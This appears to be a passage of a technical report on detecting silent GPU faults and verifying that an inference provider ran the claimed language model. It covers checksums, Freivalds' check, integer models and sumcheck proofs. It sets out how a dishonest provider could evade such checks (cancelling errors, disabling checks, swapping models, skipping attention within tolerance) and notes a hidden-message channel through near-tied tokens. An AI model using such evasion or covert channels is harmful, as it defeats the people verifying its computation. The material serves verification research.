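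The Llama 3 figure excludes corruption that nobody noticed. Lei, Zheng and colleagues looked for such corruption at ByteDance using AEGIS, a system that checks computations while a model trains (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026). In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The true rate may be higher, because AEGIS ran some checks on only a sample of operations.

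Defective GPUs are hard to detect in advance. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% emerged after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices, partly because a fault may appear only for a particular operation and range of values. When the engineers repeated the exact workload that had exposed a fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others only about once in 100 million attempts.

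Zheng and colleagues found no link between these faults and the error counts from ECC, the GPU's built-in error-correcting code for memory. They concluded that memory was not the source of the corruption, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC did not report.

### What a fault does to a model

In training, a fault can produce a NaN ("not a number", a marker for an invalid result), which spreads through later calculations until the whole cluster stops. Meta considers plausible but wrong numbers harder to deal with. These errors distort the weight updates, and training can appear to progress for weeks without improving the model.

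Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The training error spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, then spiked again at different steps in several later runs. A software bug would normally recur at the same step, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. In other cases, they spent days or weeks looking for bugs in correct code.

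For inference, the best evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers cause errors on purpose. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in a GPU's instructions while it ran six small language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. A single flip crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%.

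Crashes were far more common than silent errors. For most of the bit positions tested, fewer than 1.2% of flips changed the output without a crash. The exception was the top bit of the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its magnitude. Flipping that bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs. One flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

These results suggest that a check for hardware faults can ignore many small errors. *ReaLM* (2025) uses this idea to skip recomputation when an error would have little effect on the model's output. But real defects can differ from random bit flips. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined produced errors smaller than 0.001, which are easy to miss and can recur for as long as the chip stays in service.

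### Building the check into a GPU kernel

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. A kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the matrices into tiles, copies the tiles into a small, fast memory on the chip and multiplies them there. If a separate kernel computes the checksums, it has to read the matrices from main memory again, which can take longer than the additions themselves. Researchers therefore fuse the check with the multiplication, so that the GPU adds up the numbers while they are still on the chip. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) presented the first fully fused GPU kernel that could correct errors as well as detect them. (GEMM is short for general matrix multiplication.)

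*Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes a "global" checksum that takes less computation, with just one comparison for the whole product. In the small example, the column sums of A are 4 and 6 and the row sums of B are 11 and 15, so the four entries of AB should add up to 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134. If they don't, the GPU has to repeat the multiplication, because the checksum doesn't identify which entry is wrong.

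Fused checks can add little overhead in a large system. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, ByteDance's AEGIS slowed training by about 1.6% on average with row sums and 2.35% with both row and column sums. In production, Lei and colleagues reduced the slowdown to 0.86% by checking only a sample of the matrix products.

However, most AI software calls the chip maker's closed libraries, whose kernels can't be modified. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, designed a check that runs after an unmodified library call. It assigns each row and column a random group and a random plus or minus sign, then computes the total error for every pair of groups. Several errors will usually fall into different pairs, so the check can locate each one. It then recomputes any suspicious entry before changing it.

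On an Nvidia H100, the first stage of this check took 0.78 to 3.06 ms per product, while computing the product took 0.35 to 12.47 ms. Checking the smallest products therefore took longer than computing them.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The sums agree exactly in the small example, but they rarely do on a GPU, even when the chip is working correctly, because adding up the entries of AB involves different rounding from multiplying A by the row sums of B. The software therefore raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real faults go undetected.

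The problem is worst for the short number formats that AI models use. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has only about eight significant binary digits, so between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4. If a fault changes an entry from 1,000 to 1,001, rounding returns it to 1,000. One such rounding error would be harmless, but thousands in the same row can add up and hide a much larger fault.

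The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply BF16 numbers but add the products in FP32, a 32-bit format, and round to BF16 only at the end. A fused kernel can compute its checksums before this rounding. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) estimates that this makes the check about a thousand times more sensitive.

Lei and colleagues tested the difference by injecting errors of various sizes, with 100 repetitions for each size. They measured each error relative to the typical difference that rounding causes between FP32 checksums:

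| Relative size of the error | Caught with BF16 checksums | Caught with FP32 checksums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Production experience agreed with the test. Checksums of the rounded BF16 results never located a real fault at ByteDance.

The threshold also has to suit the data, since larger numbers produce larger rounding errors. V-ABFT computes a threshold for each row. It uses the largest, smallest and average entries to estimate how much the two sums could differ, then multiplies the estimate by a rounding constant measured on the chip. Its thresholds are 7 to 20 times the actual rounding error for FP32 and 48 to 158 times for BF16, compared with 160 to 4,200 times for an earlier statistical method. In tests, V-ABFT raised no false alarms and caught every flip in the top five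 exponent bits of BF16 numbers. It slowed matrix multiplication on Huawei's Ascend chips by 12% on average.

AEGIS adjusts its threshold as it runs, for example by doubling it after an alarm and halving it after a period without alarms. Training continues after an alarm, and the GPU recomputes the suspicious part during idle time. AEGIS reports a fault only if the two results differ in at least one bit, so a false alarm adds only a little computation.

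AEGIS also issues warnings, without this confirmation, when one GPU's checksum differences are far larger than those of other GPUs doing the same work. It issued 21 warnings during the deployment. Eleven came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce, and six from a single GPU that looked suspicious but passed every offline test. Three more came early in training, when unusual values are common.

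### Checking attention

Attention is harder to check than a single matrix product. It multiplies two matrices to get scores, applies softmax to each row of scores, and multiplies the resulting weights by a third matrix. Ordinary checksums work for the two products but not for softmax. Modern attention kernels also never write the scores to main memory, so a separate program cannot check them afterwards.

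*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds the checks into the attention kernel. To carry a checksum through the exponential function in softmax, the kernel uses the rule eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ and multiplies the exponentials, where an ordinary check would add them. For example, if two scores are 1 and 2, their checksum is 3, so the product of their exponentials should be e³.

Softmax then divides each exponential by the sum of its row. Before taking exponentials, the kernel subtracts the largest score in the row from every score, so no exponential can exceed 1 and the sum cannot exceed the number of tokens. The kernel checks whether the sum is within its possible range and replaces it with an approximation if it is not.

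When Dai and colleagues injected bit errors at a rate of one in ten million, their checksums caught 92.5% of them, compared with 48% for conventional checksums. The improvement comes from keeping eight partial sums instead of one, so two errors are less likely to end up in the same sum. Rounding set off false alarms when the threshold was below 0.4, and the check began to miss real errors when it was above 0.5.

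The softmax check caught about 97% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. If each layer ran the check just once, a 12-layer model would raise a false alarm in about half of its passes. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each one leads only to a small correction, but not if it means rerunning the model.

Together, these checks slowed attention by 13.9% on average. In simulations of four small, older models, including GPT-2, detection added 4.7% to the whole model's running time, and correcting one flipped bit in every attention computation added 9.1%. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) describes a single checksum for the whole attention step, but it is designed for specialised attention chips.

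Training allows a simpler test. Each row of attention weights adds up to one, so two of the matrices the GPU computes while working out the weight updates must have the same column sums. AEGIS compares these sums, and an error in almost any earlier part of the attention step will make them differ. This test does not work for inference, which does not compute these matrices.

### How far to trust the detection rates

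The detection rate in a fault-injection test depends on which faults the researchers inject. The easiest method is to flip a bit in the result after the multiplication finishes. Napolean and colleagues found that their check located and repaired every such fault. They then flipped bits in the running totals while the GPU was still multiplying, which is closer to what a failing circuit does. The remaining additions often reduced the effect of the flip, leaving an error only 2–9% as large as a typical entry. With the same settings, the check repaired only 55% of these faults, but it repaired all of them after they adjusted it for smaller errors.

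When 2,048 flipped bits damaged the output of Llama-2-7B, the check's repairs removed more than 99% of the resulting increase in perplexity.

Tests on broken hardware don't require researchers to choose which faults to simulate. Lei and colleagues ran AEGIS on eight machines that had produced silent errors, and it identified all eight, while the chip maker's diagnostic tests found only two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diagnostics, because all eight machines had passed offline tests before they joined the cluster.

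Of the 18 incidents in production, AEGIS found 12 by comparing two runs of the same computation rather than by using checksums. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, and AEGIS checks that both versions are identical. This adds almost no computation in training, but ordinary inference computes each result only once, so the check would require a second run.

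### Why a checksum does not stop a cheat

Suppose someone claims that AB has the rows (20, 21) and (42, 51). All four entries are wrong. The errors are +1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and +1 in the second, so they cancel in every row and column. The row sums are still 41 and 93 and the column sums are still 62 and 72, so the claim passes the checksum test.

Huang and Abraham proved that two different matrices with consistent checksums must differ in at least four entries, counting the checksums, so any fault that changes three or fewer entries leaves a mismatch. Random faults rarely change four or more entries in a way that keeps the checksums consistent, but anyone who knows the scheme can construct such a change.

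Hardware occasionally produces such a pattern too. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, point out that a fault in memory addressing can swap two columns of the result. The swap never changes the row sums, and it doesn't change the column sums either if both columns have the same total.

A row checksum is Freivalds' check with the vector r fixed at all ones, and a column checksum multiplies by the all-ones vector on the left instead of the right. With a fresh random r = (r₁, r₂), the false product above gives errors of r₁ − r₂ in the first row and r₂ − r₁ in the second. Both are zero only if r₁ = r₂, which is always true for the all-ones vector but has a probability of 1/p when the verifier draws r₁ and r₂ from a field of p elements.

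Weighted sums would catch this false product, but adding 1, −2 and 1 to three neighbouring entries of a row changes neither the plain sum nor the weighted one.

Rounding weakens the random check as well. Ji and colleagues draw the entries of r from a normal distribution, so a wrong product passes only if the random combination of its errors is smaller than the rounding tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the check would miss the false product above about 0.6% of the time. If the errors were 0.001 instead of 1, the product would pass almost every time. A cheat could therefore introduce small errors undetected, even without knowing r.

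A provider that controls the machine can simply turn the check off and report that everything passed. Random signs like those Napolean and colleagues use don't prevent this, because the provider's own software generates them.

A provider can substitute a smaller model without tampering with the check, because checksums only test whether C = AB for the matrices the GPU received. If the provider loads the smaller model's weights and the GPU multiplies them correctly, every sum will agree. To detect the substitution, the verifier would have to compute the expected sums from the claimed model's weights, as the enclave does in Slalom.

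## Rounding, nondeterminism and what counts as the same computation

Checksums need an alarm threshold because two correct runs of the same calculation on a GPU rarely agree to the last bit. These differences also make it harder to verify a whole reply, because a provider can run the right model twice on the same prompt with the same sampling seed and get two different replies.

### Why two honest runs differ

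In BF16, which rounds 1,001 to 1,000, adding 1,000, 1 and −1,000 from left to right gives 0. Adding 1,000 and −1,000 first, and then 1, gives 1. GPUs usually keep running totals in FP32, which makes the errors far smaller, but the result still depends on the order.

Each entry of a matrix product in a language model is a sum of thousands of terms, which the GPU splits into parts that it computes in parallel. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced what determines the order of the additions. The chip's circuits determine part of it. The matrix units on an Nvidia A100, for example, add eight products at a time to the running total, and other GPU generations use different groupings. Software determines the rest, because the library selects a kernel and a way of splitting long sums according to the number format, the library version and the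 shapes of the matrices. Those shapes change with the batch size (the number of requests the server handles together), so a customer's result can depend on how busy the server is.

Cankaya ran unmodified serving software on several types of GPU and got identical bits whenever the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model across GPUs stayed the same. This held across different cards of the same type, whatever the other requests in the batch contained. The only source of randomness was atomic addition, in which parallel threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. It appeared only in certain kernels for integer-quantized models.

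### How one token changes the rest of a reply

Suppose the two best candidates for the next token are "so" and "but", with scores of 14.02 and 14.01. A rounding difference of 0.02 between two runs can reverse their order. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the runs have different inputs from then on, and the replies may reach different conclusions.

Using the same sampling seed doesn't prevent this. The seed produces a random number, and each token is assigned a range of numbers whose width is proportional to the token's probability. If the random number falls close to the edge of a range, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change which token is selected.

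*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues across runs that differed only in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Replies diverged on 96.6% of benchmark problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reply length varied by up to 9,189 tokens and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by 9.15%.

A verifier that reran a BF16 model on its own hardware and required an identical output would accuse many honest providers. The claim y = F(W, x, r) is incomplete unless the definition of F specifies every rounding step or sets a tolerance for the result. A provider can replace floating-point numbers with integers, fix the order of the floating-point operations, or ask the verifier to accept any result within an error bound.

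### Serving an integer model

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 is always 1. Solberg's system, Sable, computes all of F with integers. Before each matrix product, it divides each row of inputs by the smallest power of two that makes every entry fit between −127 and 127, then rounds the entries to integers. The row (300, −50, 1,000) is divided by 8 and becomes (38, −6, 125). The definition requires halves to round up, so every machine rounds 300/8 = 37.5 to 38. Sable looks up exponentials and other nonlinear functions in published tables of integers.

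Rounding this coarsely changes the model. Solberg compared integer versions of three models with their BF16 originals. In the table below, "token match" is the share of positions in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where both versions score the same next token highest. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Token match | Increase in perplexity | MMLU, original → integer | GSM8K, original → integer |
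|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

Ordinary 8-bit serving changes tokens too, but less often. A simulated version of Qwen2.5-32B in FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point format, matched the original at 95.5% of positions and lost 0.2 points on each benchmark.

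A model's behaviour can also change in ways that its benchmark score doesn't show. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a conversational, step-by-step style. The original did so 92 times. Solberg attributes most of the integer version's lost points to this change of style. A more conventional 8-bit integer version used the style 324 times without losing points.

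The accuracy lost by using integers can be reduced. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg removed 37% of the perplexity gap by giving 12 bits instead of 8 to the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to compute its scores. He estimates that this would lengthen proving by 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384. On the two Qwen3 models, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the gap without adding any proving work. Maverick, the matrix-checking system described earlier, avoids most of the loss by using integers only inside the matrix products, but its client has to replay everything else.

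Anthropic's FlashProve also uses an integer model. According to Solberg, the integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of WikiText-2 text. The rate for Sable's Qwen2.5-32B is 13.7%, but FlashProve runs a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, so these figures are weak evidence about which rounding scheme is better. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks.

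If an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, Sable's F has no defined output and the provider cannot produce a proof. This never happened in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences of random or repetitive input. Someone who knew the weights could still search for a prompt that triggers it.

### Fixing the order of floating-point operations

A provider can instead keep floating-point numbers and make the GPU add them in the same order at every batch size. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that do this. These kernels use the same tile sizes and matrix instructions for every batch, and they split long attention sums into pieces of a fixed size. As a result, the GPU can't use the fastest configuration for each input shape.

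Reported slowdowns vary widely. Cankaya puts the loss for these kernels at about 20% of throughput. Veit gives 20% for matrix multiplication alone, and says that inference as a whole took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program. DeepSeek's 2026 technical report on its V4 models describes the overhead of its own deterministic kernels as minimal. If that holds in general, most of the earlier loss came from unoptimised kernels. Veit also quotes a loss of up to 37.9% for deterministic attention in the backward pass, which only training uses.

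These kernels do not make different chips produce identical results. Each generation of GPU groups sums in its own way and uses its own hardware approximations for functions such as the exponential. F therefore has to specify the type of chip and the software versions as well.

Cankaya proposes leaving the kernels unchanged and recording the information that determines their order of additions. Most of that information stays constant on a given server, so the provider only has to log the batch size, one integer for each pass through the model. A verifier with the weights can then repeat the computation and expect identical bits, even without the same GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on a CPU and reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia GPU bit for bit, and validated it on a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B. The emulator has to imitate each kernel's order of additions, so supporting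 a new kernel takes additional work.

Fixing or recording the order of operations makes exact re-runs possible. Freivalds' check still needs a tolerance, because even a deterministic floating-point product differs slightly from the exact product AB.

### Freivalds' check with real numbers

Ji and colleagues draw the entries of the random vector r from a normal distribution. They prove that if the arithmetic is exact, a wrong product passes with probability zero. The error goes undetected only if r satisfies a certain linear equation. In three dimensions, this would require r to lie on a given plane, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

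With rounding, the verifier accepts C if every entry of (AB − C)r is between −ε and ε. Suppose one row of C is wrong, with errors d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. The corresponding entry is d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + … + dₙrₙ, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

σ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

The probability that it falls within the tolerance is

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. If several rows are wrong, the row with the largest σ gives an upper bound. Repeating the check with independent vectors multiplies the probabilities:

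| Size of the error, σ | Missed with one vector | Missed with ten vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ε/3 | 99.7% | 97% |
| ε | 68% | 2.2% |
| 10ε | 8% | About 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100ε | 0.8% | About 10⁻²¹ |

Repeating the check is very effective at catching errors well above the tolerance but hardly helps catch errors below it. In a finite field, the check catches small errors as reliably as large ones.

Veit found the same pattern in measurements on Apple, AMD and Nvidia chips. Each trial changed a single entry of a product and ran the check with 20 random vectors. Over 40 trials for each size of error, the check never caught a change of half the threshold or less. It caught 60–82% of changes equal to the threshold and every change at least 1.5 times as large. (This threshold depends on the overall size of the matrices, so it isn't the same as ε in the table above.)

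*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to attention in a system called VeriAttn. As in Slalom, a secure enclave checks the work of an untrusted GPU. But the GPU also computes the exponentials in softmax, which are not integers, so the finite-field check doesn't apply. Instead, the enclave uses a secret normal vector to check the product of the attention weights and the values.

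For the exponentials, the enclave needs to confirm that each returned number yᵢ equals e raised to the score sᵢ. It picks secret whole numbers a₁, a₂, … and tests whether

log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

up to a tolerance. Without the secret exponents, a cheat could double one value and halve another without changing the product.

Chen and colleagues set each tolerance at twice the largest discrepancy they had seen in honest runs. They tested the two checks in prefill and in decoding, with 1,000 faulty and 1,000 clean trials each time. The checks caught every fault, raised no false alarms, and were 11 to 20 times faster than recomputing the result. However, the faults were random changes of at least 1%, so the trials don't show whether the checks would catch an adversary who keeps each change below the tolerance.

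### An error bound for each operation

A tolerance that suits one calculation can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a row of weights (1, −1) multiplies two inputs close to 1,000 and 996. Storing the inputs in BF16 can shift each of them by up to 2, so the result can be wrong by up to 4. The correct result is about 4, so the error can reach 100%. With weights of (1, 1), the same error would be 0.2% of the result. Song proves that no fixed tolerance based on the overall size of the result accepts honest work on every input. Such a tolerance might work on ordinary prompts, but a prompt chosen by an attacker could make an honest provider fail the check.

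His system, FlashProve-Next, therefore computes a separate bound for each operation from the sizes of the terms before they cancel. The provider commits in advance to a rule for each type of operation. For instance, storing a number in BF16 may change it by at most one part in 256. For a sum of products, the permitted error is a small multiple of the sum of the terms' absolute values, and the multiple grows with the number of successive additions. The proof computes an accurate reference result from the inputs the GPU used and checks that the recorded output is within the bound.

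Each check starts from recorded inputs, so the permitted errors don't build up from layer to layer. This requires the provider to record the inputs to every matrix product, which is about seven times as much data as the values at layer boundaries. When Song tried checking only at the boundaries, the rigorous bound for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, was nearly 10⁸⁸ times the size of the layer's own contribution, so the check would have accepted anything.

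In honest runs of two small models, none of the 392,928 checked blocks exceeded its error bound. The largest error was 99.4% of what its bound allowed, so some of the bounds are about as tight as possible. But this result required changing the default settings of PyTorch, the software that ran the models. By default, the GPU library stored some partial sums in BF16. On Qwen3-0.6B, this pushed 2,268 of 3,024 rows in the affected products outside their bounds, with errors up to 31 times the allowed size. An honest provider who committed to the stricter rule but kept the default settings would have failed the check.

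The bounds also detected coarser number formats. When Song simulated 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B, every quantized product was out of bounds, with typical errors 55 to about 2,100 times the limit.

### What a tolerance has to let through

Some shortcuts cause no more error than honest rounding. In a long context, attention gives most tokens a tiny weight, and skipping the tokens with the smallest weights can change the output less than rounding the weights does. Any tolerance that accepts honest rounding must also accept this shortcut.

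Song measured how much computation a provider could save this way with Qwen3-4B. His test program knew the true attention weights in advance and dropped the smallest as long as the output stayed within half of its permitted error:

| Context length in tokens | Prose | Prose, softmax total recorded | Code | Code, softmax total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 12.4% | 5.9% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
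| 16,384 | 34.2% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 23.7% |
| 32,768 | 52.2% | 33.1% | 55.1% | 36.6% |

In the "recorded" columns, the provider must also record the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Dropped tokens make this denominator too small, so recording it cuts the possible saving by roughly a third to a half.

These figures are upper limits for decoding, because a cheating provider would in practice have to guess which weights are small before computing them. Song did not test a realistic way to guess them or count savings during prefill. He excludes this shortcut from his system's guarantee and would require providers to publish the possible saving for each context length.

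A tolerance also lets a provider choose between tokens when two candidates are nearly tied, since either can fall within the bounds. Cankaya worries that an untrusted data centre could use these choices to send out hidden messages, which is one reason to require exact re-runs. Song's sampling rule limits the provider's choice but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether an integer proof covers the model customers use

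Song objects that proofs like FlashProve's cover an integer model that exists only for proving, while the software that answers customers uses BF16 or FP8. The two pick different tokens on long replies and near ties, and an honest provider then cannot prove the reply it sent. These failures also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on internal values that the provider wants to keep secret.

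Sable's accuracy figures show how serious the mismatch could be. If the two versions had an independent 86.3% chance of agreeing on each token, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row only about 5% of the time. A model's own replies are probably more predictable than encyclopedia text, so the real figure may be higher, but many replies are hundreds of tokens long, which makes a complete match less likely.

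Solberg's answer is that the provider should serve the integer model itself. The customer then receives the output of the same F that the proof covers, and the BF16 original plays no part in the claim. To find out what this would cost, he wrote serving software for the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with established software for the other formats. All the tests ran on one GPU, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512:

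| | Integer | FP8 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding one request, tokens per second | 27.5 | 25.3 | 21.0 |
| Decoding 32 requests, tokens per second | 428.5 | 542.0 | 269.7 |
| Wait for the first token, 32 requests | 38.8 s | 14.6 s | 23.2 s |
| Overall, 32 requests, tokens per second | 212.9 | 365.7 | 195.5 |

(BF16 looks slow with 32 requests partly because the GPU had memory for only about 19 of them at a time.)

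This answers the objection in principle, since a provider that serves the integer model needs no stand-in. But the provider would lose about 42% of its overall throughput compared with FP8, and some accuracy. Part of the throughput loss comes from immature software. For example, Solberg's program processes only two prompts at a time and runs its matrix products on a kernel designed for an older generation of GPU. He also tested only one model on one GPU, so it remains uncertain how much throughput and accuracy a large provider would lose.

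The objection still applies to a provider that answers in BF16 and attaches an integer proof, although the proof can be some evidence about the reply. FlashProve, for example, has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard than being the integer model's first choice. Customers may not be getting the BF16 original today anyway, because many services already run in 8-bit formats that change some of the tokens.

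A provider can make an exact claim about a slightly different, integer version of its model, or an approximate claim about the BF16 model it already serves. If it chooses the exact claim, it has to repeat its evaluations on the integer version, because the BF16 model computes a different function.

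## How the sumcheck protocol proves a whole network

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have the full result of every matrix product, plus the weights or something computed from them. Proofs built on the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, need neither. The protocol reduces a claim about a whole matrix to a claim about one number that depends on every entry. The verifier can then check a few such numbers per layer, working back through the network from the reply to the prompt. The protocol requires exact arithmetic in a finite field, so it suits integer models such as Sable's.

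### A matrix as a polynomial

Take the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) again, and number its rows and columns from 0. The following polynomial gives the entry in row x and column y:

Ã(x, y) = 1(1 − x)(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y + 3x(1 − y) + 4xy

At x = 1 and y = 0, only the third term is nonzero, and the polynomial equals 3, the first entry of A's second row. But x and y can be any elements of the field. At x = 2 and y = 3, the polynomial equals 8, and changing any single entry of A would change this value.

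Ã is the multilinear extension of A. "Multilinear" means that no variable has a power above one, and exactly one such polynomial matches a given matrix. It has one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. A 4096 × 4096 matrix needs 12 binary digits each for the row and column numbers, so its extension has 24 variables.

Two different polynomials of low degree rarely agree at a random point. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d is zero with probability at most d/p at a point whose coordinates are chosen at random from a field of p elements. With one variable, this follows from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. If two 4096 × 4096 matrices differ anywhere, the difference between their extensions is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 24, so the extensions agree at a random point with probability at most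 24/p.

The earlier false product has 51 in place of 50, so its extension differs from the true product's by xy. This difference is zero modulo 97 at 193 of the 9,409 points, or 2.05%, just under the lemma's limit of 2/97.

### The sumcheck for a matrix product

Each entry of C = AB is a sum of products, and the extensions satisfy the same equation at every point (x, y):

C̃(x, y) = Σ Ã(x, k) B̃(k, y)

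The sum runs over the columns k of A. The equation holds because both sides are multilinear in x and y and agree on every entry of C, and only one multilinear polynomial matches all those entries.

Justin Thaler applied the sumcheck protocol directly to this sum in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013). If A has n columns, k has log₂ n binary digits, and the protocol has one round for each digit:

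1. The verifier picks random points x and y, and the prover states the value of C̃(x, y).
2. The prover replaces the first digit of k with a variable, adds up the terms over all values of the other digits, and sends the resulting polynomial g. Its degree is at most 2, because A and B each contribute one factor, so three numbers describe it.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed sum, then sends a random challenge s. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum, with the first digit set to s, equals g(s).
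4. They repeat this for the other digits. After the last round there is no sum left, and the verifier only has to check that one value of Ã times one value of B̃ equals the last g(s).

For two 4096 × 4096 matrices, the prover sends 36 numbers over 12 rounds. Most of its extra work is combining the rows of A at the point x and the columns of B at the point y. That takes about 3.4 × 10⁷ multiplications, roughly 2,000 times fewer than computing the product. Solberg states that, in general, the prover's extra work is proportional to the number of entries in A and B.

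The verifier does very little work during the rounds, but computing the final values of Ã and B̃ itself would take about as much work as Freivalds' check. It avoids this work by getting those values elsewhere, with separate evidence that each is correct.

### One round modulo 97

The matrices from the earlier examples have an inner dimension of 2, so a single round is enough. Suppose the verifier picks row point 2 and column point 3. The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its extension at this point is

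2 × 19 − 3 × 22 − 4 × 43 + 6 × 50 = 100

or 3 modulo 97. At row point 2, the rows of A combine to −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6), so Ã(2, k) = 5 + k. At column point 3, the columns of B combine to (8, 10), so B̃(k, 3) = 8 + 2k. The honest prover therefore sends

g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. If the challenge is k = 4, A's extension is 9 and B's is 16, so g(4) should equal 9 × 16 = 144.

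A prover who claims the false product with 51 has to start from 106, or 9 modulo 97. The real g adds up to 3, so this prover needs a different polynomial, such as 46 + 9k + 5k²:

| | True product | False product |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed value modulo 97 | 3 | 9 |
| Polynomial sent | 40 + 18k + 2k² | 46 + 9k + 5k² |
| Sum at k = 0 and k = 1 | 100, or 3 | 106, or 9 |
| Value at k = 4 | 144, or 47 | 162, or 65 |
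| 9 × 16 | 144, or 47 | 144, or 47 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The false polynomial passes the first test and fails the second. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a false polynomial can escape detection on at most 2 of the 97 possible challenges. This one reaches that limit, since it agrees with g at k = 1 and k = 2.

With 12 rounds, a false claim passes verification with probability at most 24/p. For a prime just under 2³¹, that is about one in 89 million, which is too high if the prover can retry in private. Sable therefore draws the challenges from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, each consisting of four numbers modulo p. This reduces the error probability to about 2⁻¹¹⁹ while keeping the weights and intermediate values small.

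### From the output back to the prompt

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2008 how to chain sumchecks through a circuit made of layers of additions and multiplications. Their method, the GKR protocol, starts at the output and works backwards.

Suppose A in the example is a weight matrix and B is the output of the previous layer. The round ended with two claims, Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16. The claim about B̃ becomes the starting claim for the previous layer's sumcheck, which produces a claim about the layer before that. If the original claim is false, the prover will almost certainly have to make another false claim at each step to avoid a mismatch. The chain ends with a claim about the prompt, which the verifier knows, so the verifier would detect a false claim there.

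The verifier sees only a few numbers for each sumcheck round, never the intermediate matrices. In Sable, the chain starts from the rule that the chosen token must have the highest score (or must follow from the seed, if the model samples). It ends at the embedding table, which converts the prompt's tokens into vectors. When several later steps use the same matrix, the proof combines the claims about it using random weights, so one check covers them all.

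The prover can cover a whole reply without proving each decoding step separately. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) certify the finished sequence for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, two small language models. They point out that reproducing decoding inside the proof would require either a circuit that grows with the square of the reply's length or a computation-heavy model of computer memory. Solberg likewise proves a single pass over the prompt and reply.

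The first applications to neural networks were more limited. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) used squaring as the activation function, because a proof that handles only addition and multiplication can't express the usual ones directly, so networks had to be trained specifically for the proof. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) introduced a sumcheck for convolutions, the main operation in image classifiers. It also handled ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, by having the prover supply the binary digits of each number.

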